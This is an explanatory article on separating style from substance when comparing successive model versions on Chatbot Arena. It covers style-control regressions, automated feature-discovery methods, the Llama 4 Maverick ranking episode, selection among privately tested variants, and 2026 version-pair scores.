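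In this example, a fair report would give a raw win rate of 60% (57–63%), an estimated 56% at equal length (52–60%) and 54% on rewritten answers (51–57%). Presentation would account for roughly two fifths to three fifths of the lead, though sampling error would allow a share well outside that range. The report should give the accuracy figures alongside these win rates, because accuracy on 200 questions with known answers can't be converted into a share of 1,000 votes on mixed prompts.

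### Finding differences that nobody thought to count

A regression can correct only for features that someone has chosen to measure, and the first version of Arena's style control left out tone. Two methods automatically look for differences that a chosen list of features might miss.

*VibeCheck*, by Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), starts with pairs of answers from two models. A language model reads batches of these pairs and proposes ways the two models differ, such as being more formal or more cautious. A panel of language models then judges which answer in each pair has more of each quality. The researchers keep the qualities on which the judges agree, and use them to predict which model wrote an answer and which answer a person preferred. They then repeat the search on pairs that these qualities fail to explain.

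VibeCheck found Llama 3 70B friendlier, funnier and somewhat more controversial than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in Chatbot Arena conversations. These differences identified the model with 80% accuracy but predicted the human vote with only 61% accuracy. A personality trait contributes to a new version's lead only if the versions differ in it and voters care about it, so a striking change in personality may account for few votes.

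*What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), starts from a set of votes instead of two particular models. The researchers convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe each difference with a few features from a larger list. A language model reads the pairs in which a feature is strongest and describes that feature in plain words. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of winning.

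Preferences measured with this method varied between datasets. Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, for example, while paid annotators in some other datasets marked them down. Arena voters tended to vote against answers that refused a request. A coefficient for tone estimated from one group of voters may therefore have the wrong sign for another.

These methods also find features that aren't purely style, such as refusals. A new version that refuses fewer harmless requests has improved in substance, and one that refuses fewer dangerous requests may have become worse while winning more votes. People therefore have to read the discovered features and decide which belong in the style correction. It is safer to discover features on one half of the votes and estimate their effects on the other half, because a search through many candidates will turn up some that fit by luck.

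VibeCheck is the more direct choice for comparing two versions. The second method needs a large set of votes, so a small team could run it on public data and then measure the resulting features in its own models' answers.

### Successive versions in Arena's 2024 table

Style control can increase a new version's gain as well as shrink it. LMSYS's August 2024 table includes several versions of the same models, and the correction moved their gains and losses in both directions.

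| Older → newer version | Ranks without control | Ranks with length and markdown controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, April → May 2024 | 11 → 10 | 18 → 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, May → August 1, 2024 | 10 → 2 | 10 → 2 |
| GPT-4o, May → August 2024 | 5 → 7 | 2 → 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 → January 2024 | 16 → 17 | 11 → 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January → April 2024 | 17 → 11 | 13 → 9 |

Between April and May, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose only one place in the plain ranking but eight in the corrected one. It also rose eight places when controlling for length alone (16 to 8) or markdown alone (21 to 13). The April version apparently benefited more from its presentation than the May version did, so a team that saw only the plain ranks could have missed most of the improvement.

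The August version of GPT-4o ranked two places below the May version in the uncorrected ranking and four places below it after correction. The April update of GPT-4 Turbo is the only case in the table where the correction reduced a gain, from six places to four.

These ranks can't show what share of the gain is due to style, because they are too coarse when so many models are tied. Data from 2026 helps show which differences were reliable. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) still ranked the May version of GPT-4o above the August version, at 236th and 251st. But it ranked the January version of GPT-4 Turbo 283rd, one place above the November version, whereas the corrected table of 2024 had ranked the January version two places below. The apparent loss between those two versions was probably noise.

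### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked very differently on Arena. Meta announced a score of 1417 for what it called an experimental chat version. That score put it second in the plain ranking, and Arena reported it as fifth with style control. Some days later, Arena added the version that Meta had released for download, which ranked about 32nd.

Users who compared the experimental and released versions noticed that the experimental one wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, while the released one was more restrained. The fall from second to 32nd may reflect substance as well as style, because tuning a model to win votes can also change what it says, for instance how fully it answers.

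The fifth place with style control is more informative, because the correction covered length and markdown at the time and moved the experimental version down only three places. Most of the gap between that version and the released model therefore came from something the correction didn't cover. Tone is an obvious candidate. A team that controls for length and headings could similarly mistake a large remaining gain in its own model for substance.

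Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, according to the statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. This let outsiders read what voters had preferred. Arena also added the released model to the site and said it was changing its policies to make evaluations fair and reproducible. In November 2026, the released model ranked 260th of 427 models, a few places below Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B.

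### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can end up with a more appealing model without deliberately training it for style, by testing many variants and releasing the one with the highest score. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in one month before the Llama 4 release. They also found that some developers could withdraw the scores of variants they chose not to publish.

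Choosing the highest-scoring variant rewards lucky sampling error and any harmless-looking difference in style that voters like, as well as quality. Suppose 27 variants are equally good in substance, but style makes their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, and sampling error adds a standard deviation of 8. The highest of the 27 scores will then typically be about 34 points above the average. About 8 of those points are luck and will disappear when new people vote. The other 26 will remain, because new voters will like the same style.

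Arena responded to the criticism by saying that it had designed its policy to stop developers from simply reporting their highest test score. "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly," it wrote. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this disappointing because it didn't address developers' freedom to test dozens of models and publish only the winner. He is right, because a rule against publishing the scores of unreleased variants doesn't stop developers from using private scores to decide which variant to release.

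Arena later dealt with part of the problem. According to its changelog, since September 2025 a model tested anonymously before release has carried a "preliminary" tag until it receives enough new votes. In the example above, new votes remove the 8 points due to luck but leave the 26 due to style. Style control can remove only the part of those 26 points that comes from length and markdown. A developer who chooses among many variants under style control will tend to select for features the control doesn't measure, such as tone.

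Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every variant's score permanently and set a public limit on private testing, suggesting three variants at a time. Willison asked for something milder, a note beside each leading model with the number of variants the developer had tried and their scores. Either would help readers judge how much selection contributed to a high rank.

The same thing can happen inside a company. A team that compares ten checkpoints by win rate and reports the winner's result has unintentionally selected for luck and style. It should record how many candidates it tried and run the full procedure on the chosen checkpoint with new prompts and new votes.

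### Version pairs from 2026

LLM Reference has copied Arena's style-controlled scores from October 22, 2026, with their confidence intervals. These scores allow a few comparisons at the same reasoning effort. The margins below assume that the errors in the two scores being compared are independent.

| Older → newer version, both at high effort | Scores | Gain | Expected win rate at equal style |
|---|---|---|---|
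| Gemini 3.6 Flash → 3.7 Flash | 1483.0 → 1489.8 | 6.8 ± 6.5 | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 1489.8 → 1495.7 | 5.9 ± 6.5 | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 1483.0 → 1495.7 | 12.7 ± 6.3 | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Opus 5.5 | 1481.5 → 1508.7 | 27.2 ± 7.8 | 53.9% |

These gains are small. Each new Gemini Flash version is expected to win about 51% of votes against the previous one, and the gain from the second update could be zero. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, at maximum effort, both scored 1502 in Arena's November 22 ranking.

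In an uncorrected ranking, differences in length could easily hide differences of this size. With the 2024 coefficient and the same assumed standard deviation as before, answers 20% longer than the old version's add about 13 points, as much as Gemini Flash gained in two releases.

Reasoning effort can also change scores by about this much. In the November ranking, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored seven points higher in the entry marked "high" than in the entry with no effort level. A comparison that mixed the two settings could therefore add or hide a gain as large as the one from a Gemini Flash release.

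The choice of prompts can reverse the order of versions. On all prompts, Opus 5.5 at high effort scored 1507, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 1503 and Opus 4.7 at 1501. On prompts about software and IT, Arena (2026) scored Opus 5.5 at 1534, behind Opus 4.6 at 1537 and Opus 4.7 at 1540. That category has only a third of the votes, so the six-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Opus 4.7 may well be chance. The reversal is still a good reason not to compare a general score for one version with a coding score for another.

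Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 would be a natural test, since Arena has ranked both at high effort. At that setting, Opus 5 is not in the top 15 of the November ranking, where 15th place scored 1493. If Arena still lists Opus 5, then Opus 5.5 is at least 14 points ahead, which corresponds to an expected win rate of at least 52% at equal style. LLM Reference's top 25 includes Opus 5 only at maximum effort. Neither site's overview gives scores without the style correction, so the share of the gain that came from style remains unknown.

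The missing numbers should be in the two files of past scores that Arena released, one with style control and one without. For example, if the newer version led by 40 points without style control and 27 with it, the counted style features would account for 13 of the 40 points, or about a third.

Checking the publication dates is important because the two files haven't always been updated together. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a dataset user, andreferretti, noted that a Gemini model in the site's top ten was missing from the style-controlled file. An Arena employee updated the file by hand and promised to look into the automatic updates.
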